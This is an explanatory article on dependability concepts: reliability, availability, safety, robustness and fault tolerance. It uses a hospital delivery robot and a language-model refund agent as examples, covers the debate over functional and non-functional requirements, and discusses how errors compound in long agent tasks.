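# Dependability, Reliability, Robustness and Fault Tolerance in Robots and Software Agents

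## What is the difference between what an agent can do and how dependably it does it?

In computing and robotics, dependability is the ability of a system to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. It includes narrower properties such as reliability, availability and safety. Engineers distinguish these properties from the system's functions, which are the tasks it exists to perform. The distinction predates service robots and software agents, but it applies to both, since either may be able to do a job yet fail to do it consistently.

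This section uses two invented examples: a hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, and a customer-service agent for an online shop that reads customers' messages and issues refunds. The shop's agent is a language-model agent, in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses each action and calls software tools, such as the shop's order database and payment system, to carry it out.

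| | Hospital robot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functional capabilities | Drives from the pharmacy to a named ward | Finds the customer's order and payment |
| | Calls a lift and rides it | Decides whether the shop's refund policy covers the request |
| | Unlocks the right drawer for a nurse | Sends the money back through the payment system |
| Meta-functional attributes | Reliability: completes its rounds, shift after shift, without help | Reliability: reaches the correct decision each time the same request comes in |
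| | Safety: injures nobody and gives no patient another's medicine | Safety: makes no payments that would ruin the shop or a customer |
| | Fault tolerance: still reaches the ward after one of its sensors fails | Robustness: copes with misspelt, rambling or contradictory messages |

A functional capability is a task the agent can carry out, such as riding a lift, while a meta-functional attribute, such as reliability, is a property of how the agent performs its functions. One successful trip is enough to show that the robot can ride the lift, but showing that it does so reliably takes repeated trips.

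A functional requirement is usually defined as stating what a system shall do, while a second kind of requirement states how it shall do it. For example, "The robot shall deliver packages to ward 6" is a functional requirement, and "it shall complete 99 deliveries in 100 without help from staff" is of the second kind. This second kind has several names. "Non-functional" is the most common in software engineering, and Rüdiger, Wagner and Badreddin (2007), in *Behavior Based Description of Dependability*, use it for the properties a mobile robot must satisfy while it performs its functions. "Extra-functional" means the same but avoids suggesting that these properties serve no function. *Quality Attributes*, a report by Barbacci, Klein and colleagues (1995) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, uses that term in its title. Kopetz (2011), in the textbook *Real-Time Systems*,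 uses "meta-functional" for attributes that concern the quality of service over an extended interval of time. The lists of properties under these names differ (Rüdiger and colleagues include cost, portability and even functionality itself), and some critics dispute the boundary between the two kinds of requirement, but all the lists include dependability and safety.

### The dependability scheme

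The standard vocabulary goes back to 1980, when technical groups from the IEEE Computer Society and the International Federation for Information Processing set up a joint committee on terminology. Jean-Claude Laprie, a computer scientist at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, published a synthesis in 1985. He chose the word "dependability" because "reliability" already had a narrow technical meaning. A book in five languages followed in 1992, and Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published a much fuller statement in 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*.

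The 2004 statement begins with function and service. The function of a system is what people intend it to do. Its service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and service is correct when it implements the function. So a robot is never simply reliable; it is reliable at delivering medicines, or at whatever else its function may be. Dependability then has five attributes:

- availability: the system is ready to serve correctly when someone calls on it
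- reliability: it goes on serving correctly, without a break
- safety: it has no catastrophic consequences for its users or surroundings
- integrity: nobody and nothing alters it improperly
- maintainability: people can repair it and modify it

Security needs a sixth property, confidentiality, meaning that nobody obtains information without authorisation. Avižienis and colleagues treat security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

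Availability and reliability are easy to confuse. Barbacci and colleagues separate them with the example of an automatic landing system. It must be ready when the pilots call on it, so its availability has to be high, but it does not have to keep running for long, so its long-term reliability matters less. Kopetz gives the arithmetic. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability that it is still delivering its service t hours after a start in working order is

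R(t) = exp(−λt),

and the mean time to failure, MTTF, is 1/λ. With MTTR for the mean time to repair, availability is

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR).

Suppose one hospital robot breaks down every 200 hours on average and takes two hours to repair, while another freezes every two hours and takes 72 seconds to restart. Both are available 99% of the time, but the first has about a 95% chance of getting through a ten-hour shift without a failure, while the second has less than a 1% chance.

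This counts against a proposal by Rüdiger and colleagues to cut the list for autonomous mobile robots to safety, availability and maintainability. They consider confidentiality relatively unimportant for a robot, and they argue that safety already covers severe integrity failures and that an availability requirement makes a reliability requirement redundant. But it does so only if the robot must be available at every instant of its mission, which amounts to requiring reliability. If the robot must be available only for a percentage of the time, the freezing robot meets the requirement. Dropping confidentiality also looks wrong for a machine whose drawers carry patients' names.

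No real system has any of these attributes completely. Avižienis and colleagues therefore add a second definition, under which a system is dependable if it avoids service failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Someone has to decide what is acceptable, and they can get it wrong. The specification for AAS, a planned replacement for the ageing air traffic control systems of the United States, at first allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues give the original figure as an example of an unjustifiably high requirement, which can raise costs or cause a project to fail. AAS did fail, at a cost of $1.5 billion.

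Nobody has found an agreed way to combine the attributes into one quantitative judgement. The 2004 statement left unified measures to future work. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) still uses the same five attributes and describes the task of combining them as open.

### From fault to failure

The scheme treats faults, errors and failures as separate steps, although the words are near-synonyms in everyday English. A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge the cause to be. A fault can lie dormant for years, and an error can disappear before anyone outside the system notices it, either because the system never uses the wrong value or because redundancy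 catches it.

Here is one such chain in the hospital robot. A technician fits new drive wheels, 2% smaller than the old ones, and leaves the old diameter in the software's settings. The wrong setting is the fault, which Avižienis and colleagues call a configuration fault. It stays dormant while the robot sits on its charger. Once the robot drives off, the software calculates distance from the turns of the wheels and counts 200 metres when the robot has covered 196. The resulting wrong position is the error. For days it causes no failure, because the robot's laser scanner detects door frames and corners and the software uses them to correct the estimate. Then a delivery takes the robot down a long, bare corridor where the scanner has nothing to detect. The failure occurs when the robot stops one door short and unlocks the drawer meant for the next room.

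In the refund agent, the fault is in the harness, the ordinary software that builds the language model's input, runs its tools, keeps state and schedules checks. A programmer wrote the harness to record a payment as unsuccessful if no reply arrives within ten seconds. On most days the payment system replies in one second and the fault stays dormant. On the evening of a big sale, a reply takes fifteen seconds. The money has left the shop's account, but the harness has recorded the payment as unsuccessful, and this false record is the error. The language model takes the record as input and orders the refund again. The customer receives $80 twice, which is the failure.

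The chain can continue, because one system's failure is an external fault for any system that depends on it. The duplicate payment, for example, may produce errors in the shop's accounts. Likewise, a dead sensor is a failure of the sensor and a fault in the robot. Some engineers find these shifts of viewpoint more confusing than helpful. Barbacci and colleagues mention a proposal, by one of them and another colleague, to abolish the word "error", and say they keep the three terms only because the usage is so well established.

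Where the chain begins is also a matter of judgement. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell (2001), in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, call fault a concept "that serves to stop recursion", because one could keep asking why the technician forgot the setting, why the hospital had no checklist, and so on. The cause worth naming depends on who is asking. This does little harm with wheels but is more awkward with language models. When the refund agent misreads a date, the shop may blame the model's training and the model's developer may blame a missing date check in the harness, and both diagnoses fit the definition of a fault.

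A system can follow its specification exactly and still fail, because the 2004 statement defines failure relative to the intended function, not the specification. Suppose the shop's refund policy doesn't mention gift cards, and the agent refunds a gift card purchase in cash. The agent has complied with the policy, but the shop will still call the result wrong, and the fault lies in the policy. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

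The scheme lists four means of dealing with faults. Fault prevention keeps faults out, for instance through a maintenance procedure that makes the technician enter the new wheel size. Fault removal finds and corrects the ones that get in, by testing before release and by repair afterwards. Fault tolerance keeps the service correct while a fault is active, usually by detecting the error and recovering from it, as the robot does in corridors with enough door frames. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will cause trouble and how bad the trouble will be. Avižienis and colleagues say that prevention and tolerance provide the ability to deliver trustworthy service, while removal and forecasting provide grounds for confidence in that ability. Lussier, Chatila and colleagues (2004), in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, instead group prevention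 and removal as fault avoidance, and tolerance and forecasting as fault acceptance, since avoidance almost never succeeds completely.

### Robustness and fault tolerance

People who built autonomous robots needed both fault tolerance, a term from computing, and robustness, a term from robotics. Lussier and colleagues were well placed to compare the two because they worked at LAAS, Laprie's laboratory, whose control software ran a tour-guide robot called Rackham at a museum in Toulouse. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, had recorded seventeen definitions of "robustness" from various sciences. Lussier and colleagues read all seventeen as concerning correct service despite possibly adverse situations, but differing in which situations count. Some definitions include every situation, some only the adverse ones, some only the adverse ones that a specification mentions, and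 some only the adverse ones that it leaves out.

In this general sense robustness includes fault tolerance, because a fault is one kind of adverse situation. To get two useful terms, Lussier and colleagues narrowed the wider one:

- Robustness is the delivery of correct service in adverse situations that arise from an uncertain environment. Their examples are an unexpected obstacle and a change in lighting that affects the sensors.
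- Fault tolerance is the delivery of correct service despite faults in the system's own resources. Their examples are a flat tyre, a sensor malfunction and a software fault.

A bed parked across the corridor tests the hospital robot's robustness, while a burnt-out wheel motor tests its fault tolerance. For the refund agent, a customer who gives two contradictory order numbers tests robustness, and a harness that loses half the conversation tests fault tolerance. The distinction is useful because the two properties need different tests. Testers check robustness by changing the surroundings and leaving the agent intact, and they check fault tolerance by breaking a part on purpose, which is called fault injection.

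Lussier and colleagues acknowledge that some cases are hard to classify, especially those involving input and output devices, but they do not pursue the point. When low sun through a window dazzles the robot's camera, the change in lighting belongs to the environment, but the camera has also malfunctioned if its automatic exposure should have coped. The refund agent has more of these cases because many of its tools may belong to someone else. If the payment system does not reply, the failure is a fault in the shop's own resources if the shop runs the system, but part of an uncertain environment if the shop rents the service from a bank. The agent has to cope with the same problem either way. The label depends on where the designers draw the boundary of the system, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that uncertain boundaries make the basic concepts "surprisingly difficult" to clarify.

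Other authors define robustness more widely, or just differently. Avižienis and colleagues define it as dependability with respect to external faults, which include operators' mistakes, deliberate attacks and physical interference. Since a system may tolerate external faults as well as internal ones, robustness in this sense overlaps with fault tolerance. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell also define it more narrowly as dependability with respect to erroneous inputs, which suits the refund agent but hardly applies to a bed in a corridor. *Soft Computing Techniques for Dependable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) limits robustness to a known range of disturbances and assigns unanticipated and malicious events to security. This is nearly the reverse of the LAAS definition, which covers situations that nobody specified in advance. A statement that an agent is robust is therefore hard to use unless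 its author specifies what the agent is robust against.

### One attribute without another

Suppose the hospital's specification sets delivery times but no speed limit near patients. For a year the robot meets every delivery time while moving too fast for a frail person to step aside, and then it knocks someone down. The robot was reliable but unsafe, because it met a specification that left out a safety requirement. Barbacci and colleagues describe a similar case, an avionics system that keeps operating under adverse conditions while it directs the aircraft into a collision course. They call the system "dependable but unsafe", using "dependable" to mean that it delivers the specified service, and they attribute the paradox to incorrectly specified services.

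The formal definitions of Rüdiger and colleagues lead to the same diagnosis. Let B be the set of all paths through the robot's possible states that count as correct behaviour, and let S be a safe area around B, which the robot cannot leave without catastrophic consequences. The robot is reliable as long as its path stays in B, and safe as long as its path stays in S. Since B lies inside S by definition, a robot that always behaves correctly is also safe, provided that B is specified properly. The people who specified B for the speeding robot made the mistake of including some behaviour that lay outside S.

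Avižienis and colleagues judge how severe a failure is by comparing its harm with the benefit of correct service. In a minor failure the harm is about as large as the benefit, and in a catastrophic one it is orders of magnitude larger or beyond comparison. By that standard, the duplicate $80 refund is minor, and a dose of the wrong medicine may be catastrophic.

In states outside B but inside S, the robot does no work and no harm. Engineers call these safe states. The robot might stand still, for example, or hand over to a person. After a sensor fault, the hospital robot parks against the wall and waits for a technician. It is then safe but unavailable, like the railway signalling system in Barbacci and colleagues that stops whenever it fails. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) describes a crashed system as having minimal reliability and maximal safety, which is true only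 where stopping is harmless. Kopetz points out that a railway can set all its signals to red, whereas a flight control system has no safe state and must keep providing at least a minimal service. A hospital robot carrying an urgent antidote may be more like the flight control system, because stopping could harm the patient.

An agent can be capable of a task without doing it reliably. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent to return a coat 29 days after buying it, and the shop accepts returns for 30 days. The shop's programmers run the agent on this message ten times. Eight times it approves the refund, and twice it miscounts the days and refuses. (A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so identical requests can lead to different actions.) The agent can do the task, and a demonstration would probably go well, but at that rate a shop with a thousand such customers would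 wrongly turn away about 200. Dependability engineers knew of faults that were hard to reproduce long before language models. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive, or soft, when nobody can systematically reproduce the conditions that activate it. They hold that most of the faults left in large and complex software are of this type, because they need rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. The agent's miscounting is also unpredictable from run to run, but it needs no rare combination, since it happens one time in five on an ordinary request.

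## Is the line between functional and non-functional properties sound?

Functional requirements are usually said to state what a system does, and non-functional ones how it does it. This rule works for the hospital robot, whose deliveries are functional and whose success rate is non-functional. It works less well for a requirement such as "After a crash, the refund agent shall check which payments went through before it pays anyone else," which describes an action but whose purpose is reliability. Real specifications contain many such requirements, so the rule is a poor way to classify sentences. But a task still differs from how well an agent performs it, and a more careful definition can preserve that difference, so some researchers go too far when they conclude that the separation is largely artificial.

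### No agreed definition

Martin Glinz's *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007) compares thirteen textbooks, standards and other sources. Glinz found broad agreement that functional requirements concern a system's functions or behaviour, but no such agreement about what non-functional requirements are. Two of the sources, both IEEE standards, do not define the term "non-functional requirement" at all.

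The other definitions rely on words such as "attribute", "quality" and "constraint", which different authors use differently. One textbook counts every non-functional requirement as an attribute. An IEEE standard of 1998 reserves "attribute" for certain qualities, such as security and portability, and lists performance separately. "Quality" and "constraint" also fit functional requirements unless defined more narrowly. The ISO 9000 standard defines quality as the degree to which a thing's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements, and these include functional requirements such as paying the right refund. Every requirement is also a constraint, since it rules out designs that do not meet it.

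One glossary in the collection, from a European project, lists failure and recovery as non-functional. Glinz objects that a system's behaviour when it fails and recovers is clearly functional. The objection matters for dependability because much of fault tolerance consists of this behaviour.

Schemes for subdividing non-functional requirements also conflict. Suppose the refund agent must answer within 30 seconds. The 1998 standard has a category for performance. The textbook that refers only to attributes would probably class the requirement as efficiency, while another textbook has categories for product, organisational and external requirements. Glinz adds that many schemes mix up what a requirement concerns, how its author expressed it, and whether the system must meet it fully or only to some degree.

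### One requirement in three wordings

His most serious charge is that the label can change with the wording. Here is a security requirement for the refund agent, written in three ways:

- The agent shall prevent anyone but the buyer from obtaining a refund.
- Fewer than one refund in 100,000 shall go to someone other than the buyer.
- Before ordering a refund, the agent shall email a code to the address on the order and wait until the customer types it in.

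By the usual definitions, the general aim and the fraud rate are non-functional, while the email code is functional because it describes something the agent does. Yet the shop wants all three for the same reason, to keep thieves from collecting refunds. The wording also determines how engineers can check the result. In Glinz's scheme, they can test or formally verify a requirement that describes an operation, and measure one that gives a quantity. They cannot directly verify a purely qualitative requirement, so they must rely on people's judgement, prototypes or a derived measure.

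The example shows a little less than Glinz thinks, because the email code is one means of limiting fraud, not just a new wording of that aim. A thief who has broken into the buyer's mailbox will pass the check, so the agent could meet the email-code requirement perfectly while the fraud rate rose above one in 100,000. The rewriting has replaced an aim with a mechanism, and a mechanism is naturally a function. The practical danger is that the shop keeps only the email-code requirement and nobody counts the stolen refunds.

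Glinz at first wanted to drop both terms and, in *Rethinking the Notion of Non-Functional Requirements* (2005), proposed describing each requirement by separate facets, such as its kind and its representation. By 2007 he thought this too radical, because engineers need to tell functional concerns from others in practice. His replacement definitions start from the concern, or matter of interest, that led someone to state the requirement. An engineer asks the questions below in order and stops at the first yes.

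| Did someone state the requirement in order to specify... | Class | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| behaviour, data, inputs or reactions to inputs? | Functional | Send the money back through the payment system |
| limits on timing, speed, volume or throughput? | Performance | Answer within 30 seconds |
| a specific quality of the system or a part of it? | Specific quality | Send fewer than one refund in 100,000 to the wrong person |
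| any other restriction, or a prescribed solution? | Constraint | Keep customers' data on servers in the shop's own country |

Glinz groups performance requirements and specific quality requirements together as attributes, and defines a non-functional requirement as "an attribute of or a constraint on a system". Reliability and security are attributes, and the location of the servers is a constraint. Under this scheme, all three wordings of the refund requirement are specific quality requirements, because the shop stated each of them for security.

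The questions also work when a quality matters so much that people name it first. Glinz remarks that if you ask a physicist what the software for a particle detector must do, one of the first answers will be that it must cope with the volume of data, which is a performance requirement. A nurse asked the same about the hospital robot might well say that it must not run anyone over.

The drawback is that nobody can classify a requirement from its text alone. If the programmer who asked for the email code has left and the document gives no reason for it, a reader can't tell whether the code is meant to stop thieves or to collect valid addresses for marketing. Glinz called the work mainly theoretical and left its practical usefulness for others to investigate.

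Safe states are especially hard to classify. In *Do Software Architectures Meet Extra-Functional or Non-Functional Requirements?*, Cesare Pautasso and Olaf Zimmermann (2020) argue about an online supermarket that accepted Pautasso's order during the pandemic and cancelled it days later for lack of capacity. Pautasso thinks the shop should have stopped taking orders when it was full, and he calls this, half-seriously, a requirement to be non-functional. Zimmermann replies that the requirement is functional because people can observe, specify and test the refusal of orders, and the two end in a truce. When the hospital robot parks against the wall after a sensor fault, the parking is functional by Zimmermann's test, but by Glinz's questions it belongs to safety, since the hospital asked for it to protect people.

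### What companies file as non-functional

Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, examined how companies use the label "non-functional". They collected 11 industrial specifications from five companies, for systems in finance, railways, traffic management and other fields. The companies had labelled 346 of the 1,841 requirements as "non-functional", as "quality" or with the name of a particular quality. The researchers dropped 56 of these that were out of scope or too vague to understand. Of the rest, they kept 117 whole, kept part of 76 and split 97 compound requirements into 337 single ones, which gave them 530 to classify.

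They mainly asked whether each requirement describes the system's behaviour or its representation, meaning how it is written, built or technically realised. A requirement that the software run on the OS/2 operating system concerns representation. Behaviour may be visible at the interface, as when a railway system must handle a given number of trains per line. It may also be internal, as when the system must restart critical components after a failure or restore a running configuration after a crash.

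| What the requirement describes | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour at the interface | 273 | 51.5% |
| Internal behaviour | 123 | 23.2% |
| Representation | 134 | 25.3% |

About 75% of the "non-functional" requirements describe behaviour. Eckhardt and colleagues conclude that most such requirements are not really non-functional, and that engineers can elicit, specify and analyse many of them in the same way as functional ones. Testers could have written system tests for the 51.5% that concern the interface. The researchers had also seen companies keep functional and non-functional requirements in separate documents, which led to systems failing acceptance tests run by an outside firm.

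The 75% depends partly on which requirements are counted. The researchers found that 117 of the 530 were essentially mislabelled functional requirements. If all of these describe behaviour, leaving them out lowers the behavioural share to about 68%. The researchers also classified 68 requirements that refer to a standard as representation, because they could not consult the standards. Leaving those out instead raises the share to about 86%, so a clear majority describes behaviour either way.

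The classification is a weaker point. In a preliminary study, independent raters agreed so seldom that the researchers judged their categories unclear. They then refined the scheme, drew up a decision tree and a list of 13 common patterns, and had two of the researchers classify the requirements together. Working together may have made the judgements more careful, but it doesn't measure whether other people would reach the same ones. The wording of a requirement also affected its category, as Glinz had predicted. "The system shall authenticate the user" counted as interface behaviour, and "the system shall contain an authentication component" as internal behaviour. This affects the split between interface and internal behaviour but not the 75%, since both count as behavioural.

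The study's eleven specifications also cannot represent the whole industry, confidentiality agreements prevent others from repeating the analysis, and choosing requirements by their labels may have missed relevant ones. The researchers had not yet classified the requirements that the companies called functional, so the study does not directly compare the two groups.

Even if the 75% figure is right, it does not follow that reliability is a function. Eckhardt and colleagues use "functional" broadly, to include any behaviour at the interface, with its timing and probabilities. A requirement of "99 deliveries in 100" is functional in that sense, because an observer can count the deliveries, but one successful delivery is still different from a record of many. The study is good evidence that engineers can test many of these properties, so they should not use the label "non-functional" as an excuse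 for leaving them vague. Companies seem to leave them vague, since only 18 of the 396 behavioural requirements use probabilities, although 86 of the 530 requirements concern reliability.

### What the separation does to development

*On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016) reports a survey of 103 practitioners, nearly all with more than three years' experience with requirements. Ninety-one said they document non-functional requirements, which the paper calls "quality requirements", and 77 of those practitioners keep them apart from functional requirements, by label or in a separate section.

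The two kinds of requirement differ most in testing. One respondent said that test cases are quite easy to derive from functional requirements but that no method exists for deriving them from quality requirements. Another reported that specialists from outside the project team usually run the performance tests. Respondents also said that quality requirements shape a system's architecture, so designers must consider them early. They added that performance can decline during development, so someone has to keep monitoring it.

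People who separate functional from non-functional requirements said that a dedicated section keeps quality in focus. People who mix them claimed the same advantage, because mixing keeps the team aware that a feature must also work, for instance, at a high temperature. Those who separate them also liked having the relevant information in one place and getting more focused tests, but some complained that links between the two sets take a lot of effort to maintain and that some quality requirements go untested. Many gave company practice or a customer's request as their reason, almost always without justifying it.

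The survey found no direct link between separating functional from non-functional requirements and good or bad consequences, and the researchers infer that the practice is guided more by expectations than by evidence. That inference seems fair as a description of the reasons respondents gave. But the survey is weak evidence that separation makes no difference, because only 14 respondents document both kinds of requirement without separating them, and only five of those described any drawbacks. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists and social networks, and they reported their own impressions.

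The complaints about untested requirements still matter in practice. Suppose the requirements for a hospital robot put its speed limit near patients in the chapter on safety, but the test team works from the chapter on deliveries. The robot may then pass every delivery test while moving at a dangerous speed.

### What a word like "robust" leaves out

Better classification would not help with a requirement that has too little content to test. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, raised this problem for robots in a contribution to a research roadmap for euCognition, a European network on cognitive systems, written partly in response to a January 2007 meeting at Munich Airport. Sloman found the meaning of words such as "robust", "flexible" and "autonomous" obscure, although they are so familiar that they seem to need no explanation. He argued that they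 need analysis before being used to specify requirements or research goals, especially in publicly funded projects. He offered his own analyses as first drafts.

Someone testing the requirement "The hospital robot shall be robust" does not know whether to park a bed in the corridor, dim the lights or send the robot to a ward that has moved, nor which of the robot's tasks should keep working. A robot might navigate around any number of beds yet open the wrong drawer whenever two patients share a surname. "Robust" is therefore a second-order word. It describes how a function holds up over a range of conditions, and it seems to have no definite content until someone specifies the function and the conditions. "Flexible" needs the same additions, since a refund agent may cope with any style of writing and still be unable to handle an order paid for with two cards.

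A single score for robustness would therefore hide most of what a buyer needs to know. Sloman (2008) makes a similar point about comparing animal or machine designs in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*. An assessment can be a structured description of strengths and weaknesses "in various conditions and in relation to various functions", as in the more useful consumer reports, rather than a number or a ranking.

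### Requirements about other requirements

*An Ontological Interpretation of Non-Functional Requirements* (Guizzardi, Li and colleagues, 2014) gives the most careful defence of the distinction. It draws on ontology, the study of what kinds of thing exist, which computer scientists use to give their terms exact meanings. The paper defines a functional requirement as one that refers to a function, which is a capability that shows itself as behaviour when the right situation arises. A non-functional requirement refers to a quality, which cannot exist without something that has it. For example, a delivery time cannot exist without a delivery.

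Under this distinction, a requirement can be both functional and non-functional. Guizzardi and colleagues accept that "the system shall collect real-time traffic information" belongs to both categories until someone splits it, because it refers to both the collecting and the timeliness of the information. They also reject the idea that functional requirements are precise and non-functional ones vague. For example, "the agent shall deal with complaints" is functional but vague, and "the agent shall answer within 30 seconds" is non-functional but precise.

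In a companion paper, Li, Horkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology*, turn the idea into a notation. They treat a quality as a mathematical function that takes a subject and returns a value, and a requirement states the region in which the value must lie:

Q(SubjT): QRG

Here Q is the quality, SubjT the type of thing that has it, and QRG the desired region. The formula means that for every x of type SubjT, the value Q(x) lies within QRG. For the hospital robot, one such requirement would be:

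delivery time (delivery to a ward): ≤ 20 minutes

As it stands, this covers every delivery, including those during a fire alarm. Li and colleagues point out that blanket requirements of this kind are expensive at best and impossible to satisfy at worst. They therefore add three "meta-qualities", which describe how far a system fulfils another requirement:

- Universality is the share of cases in which the requirement holds. If a shop must authenticate all its users but can tolerate 1% failures, the requirement becomes U(authenticate user): 99%.
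- Gradability is the degree to which the requirement holds in a given case. A delivery that takes 21 minutes nearly meets a limit of 20.
- Agreement is the degree to which observers agree that the requirement holds. It suits subjective demands, such as that nurses should find the robot unobtrusive.

The robot's reliability requirement is now U(deliver to ward 6 without help): 99%. It contains the functional requirement, so nobody can state it without saying, or at least assuming, what the robot is to do. But "deliver to ward 6" makes sense without any percentage. This asymmetry is the best reason for keeping the distinction, and the finding that most such requirements describe behaviour does not weaken it. The word Kopetz uses, "meta-functional", suits requirements of this form because they are about the fulfilment of other requirements.

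The account fits reliability and robustness better than safety. A robot that rolls off its charger and crushes somebody's foot is unsafe, even though it was not performing any function at the time. Safety is still a quality on this view, but it is a quality of the whole robot rather than of how it performs its functions.

The email code is still hard to classify. Glinz would classify it under security because of its purpose, but under the ontological account it is functional because it refers to something the agent must be able to do. The disagreement does little harm if the shop records the code as a function and the fraud rate as an attribute, and notes that the function serves that attribute. Parking after a sensor fault can be treated in much the same way, as a function that serves safety.

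Li and colleagues tried their language on 370 non-functional requirements from 15 projects and report that it could handle and clarify them. This shows that the language can express ordinary requirements, but not that teams who use it build more dependable systems. Working engineers may benefit most from asking anyone who demands that something always hold whether they could live with less, and if so, how much less.

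### Function, disturbance and tolerated loss

Recent work on autonomous systems distinguishes qualities from capabilities but requires engineers to check both. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines robustness as the ability to continue functioning, "possibly providing a lower level of service", after a hardware or software fault or incorrect input. This definition covers both what this report earlier calls robustness and what it calls fault tolerance. It also allows for some loss of service but, because it is general, cannot specify how much a particular hospital should accept.

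A usable robustness requirement therefore has three parts: the function that must continue, the disturbance it must withstand, and the loss that people will tolerate. The loss may be a delay, a less accurate result, a lower rate of success or a call for human help. For the hospital robot, some of the requirements might be these:

| Function | Disturbance | Tolerated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver routine medicines to ward 6 within 20 minutes | A parked bed leaves a gap of one metre | Two minutes' delay |
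| Deliver routine medicines to ward 6 within 20 minutes | A parked bed blocks the corridor | Ten minutes' delay in 95% of such deliveries; a porter takes over the rest |
| Deliver an urgent antidote to ward 6 within five minutes | A parked bed blocks the corridor | One minute's delay, with an immediate call to a porter |
| Unlock the right patient's drawer at the right door | A bare corridor gives the laser scanner nothing to detect | The drawer stays locked until a nurse confirms the room |

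The same bed in the same corridor calls for different behaviour depending on what the robot is carrying, which "The robot shall be robust to obstacles" would have hidden. Each row also gives the test team something to do. They can park a bed across the corridor, send the robot out repeatedly and count how many deliveries arrive within 30 minutes. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the blocked corridor narrows the subject of the requirement, and universality expresses the loss:

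U(delivery time (routine delivery to ward 6 while a bed blocks the corridor): ≤ 30 minutes): 95%

If the hospital adds that the robot must never open the wrong drawer, the designers can't tell when they have done enough. The question about living with less therefore applies here too, even if the answer is one wrong drawer in many millions of deliveries.

These requirements belong with the functions they qualify. Glinz recommends attaching each attribute to the parts of the system model that it affects, and to the root of the model only if it applies everywhere. The bed requirements would then be attached to deliveries, while a limit on collision force would be attached to the root, because it applies even when the robot is driving back to its charger. *Enhancing Non-functional Requirements Elicitation and Analysis of Robotic Systems* uses simulation to study how a robot's surroundings affect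 such requirements. It extends the idea to control software by proposing that non-functional constraints be placed within the functional goals of a behaviour tree, a branching plan from which a robot selects its next action.

No list of disturbances will be complete because, as Sloman observes, environments change and neither evolution nor human designers can anticipate every development. The hospital therefore needs one more requirement to cover unlisted situations. In these, the robot may abandon the delivery, but it must stop where people can get past, keep its drawers locked and call a porter.

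## Why are safety, robustness and fault tolerance ranked with task capability?

People who call dependability as important as task capability may mean any of three things:

- Early consideration: designers deal with safety, robustness and fault tolerance from the start, and do not leave them until the agent can do its tasks.
- A binding limit: the agent must meet a minimum standard, such as one wrong drawer in a million deliveries, and no gain in capability makes up for missing it.
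- Equal weight: the property and the capability count the same in a score, so a gain in one makes up for an equal loss in the other.

Ranking safety, robustness and fault tolerance with task capability can mean setting a binding limit on each property or giving it equal weight in a score. These two approaches are incompatible for the same property, because a score allows designers to trade it for capability and a binding limit forbids that trade. The arguments for the ranking concern the length of tasks, the severity of failures, the agent's autonomy and the difficulty of late changes, and they support different senses of the ranking.

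### Long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, every step must succeed, and each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened in the others. The probability that the whole task succeeds is then

P(success) = p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9995 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

If a hospital robot's round has 100 steps, counting each door, lift and drawer, and the robot gets 99% of steps right, it finishes about 37% of its rounds. To finish 95% of them, it needs to get about 99.95% of steps right (the hundredth root of 0.95), which allows about one error in 2,000 steps.

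Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that an agent completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 0.5 this gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. The increase in p adds only 0.9 percentage points to the success rate on a one-step test, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long.

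An agent can also reach a success rate of 0.999 per step by correcting itself. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and corrects 90% of those errors before they do any damage, only 0.1% of steps go wrong. Success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, although the agent makes as many errors as before. The argument that long tasks require reliability therefore also supports fault tolerance.

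Because errors compound over many steps, reliability should be considered early, alongside task capability. A team that wants a 100-step agent has to plan for very accurate steps or for ways to catch errors. This does not justify giving reliability and capability equal weight, because the value of reliability depends on the length of the task. Raising the success rate of each step from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point of success to a one-step task and about 54 points to a 100-step task, so no fixed weight suits both. Compounding also does not set a minimum level of reliability, because reliability matters here only as a means of finishing the task.

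### Errors that are not independent

Real agents don't meet the formula's assumptions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which language-model agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. If errors were independent, that ratio would be 1. Agents also solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, so a single error was not always fatal.

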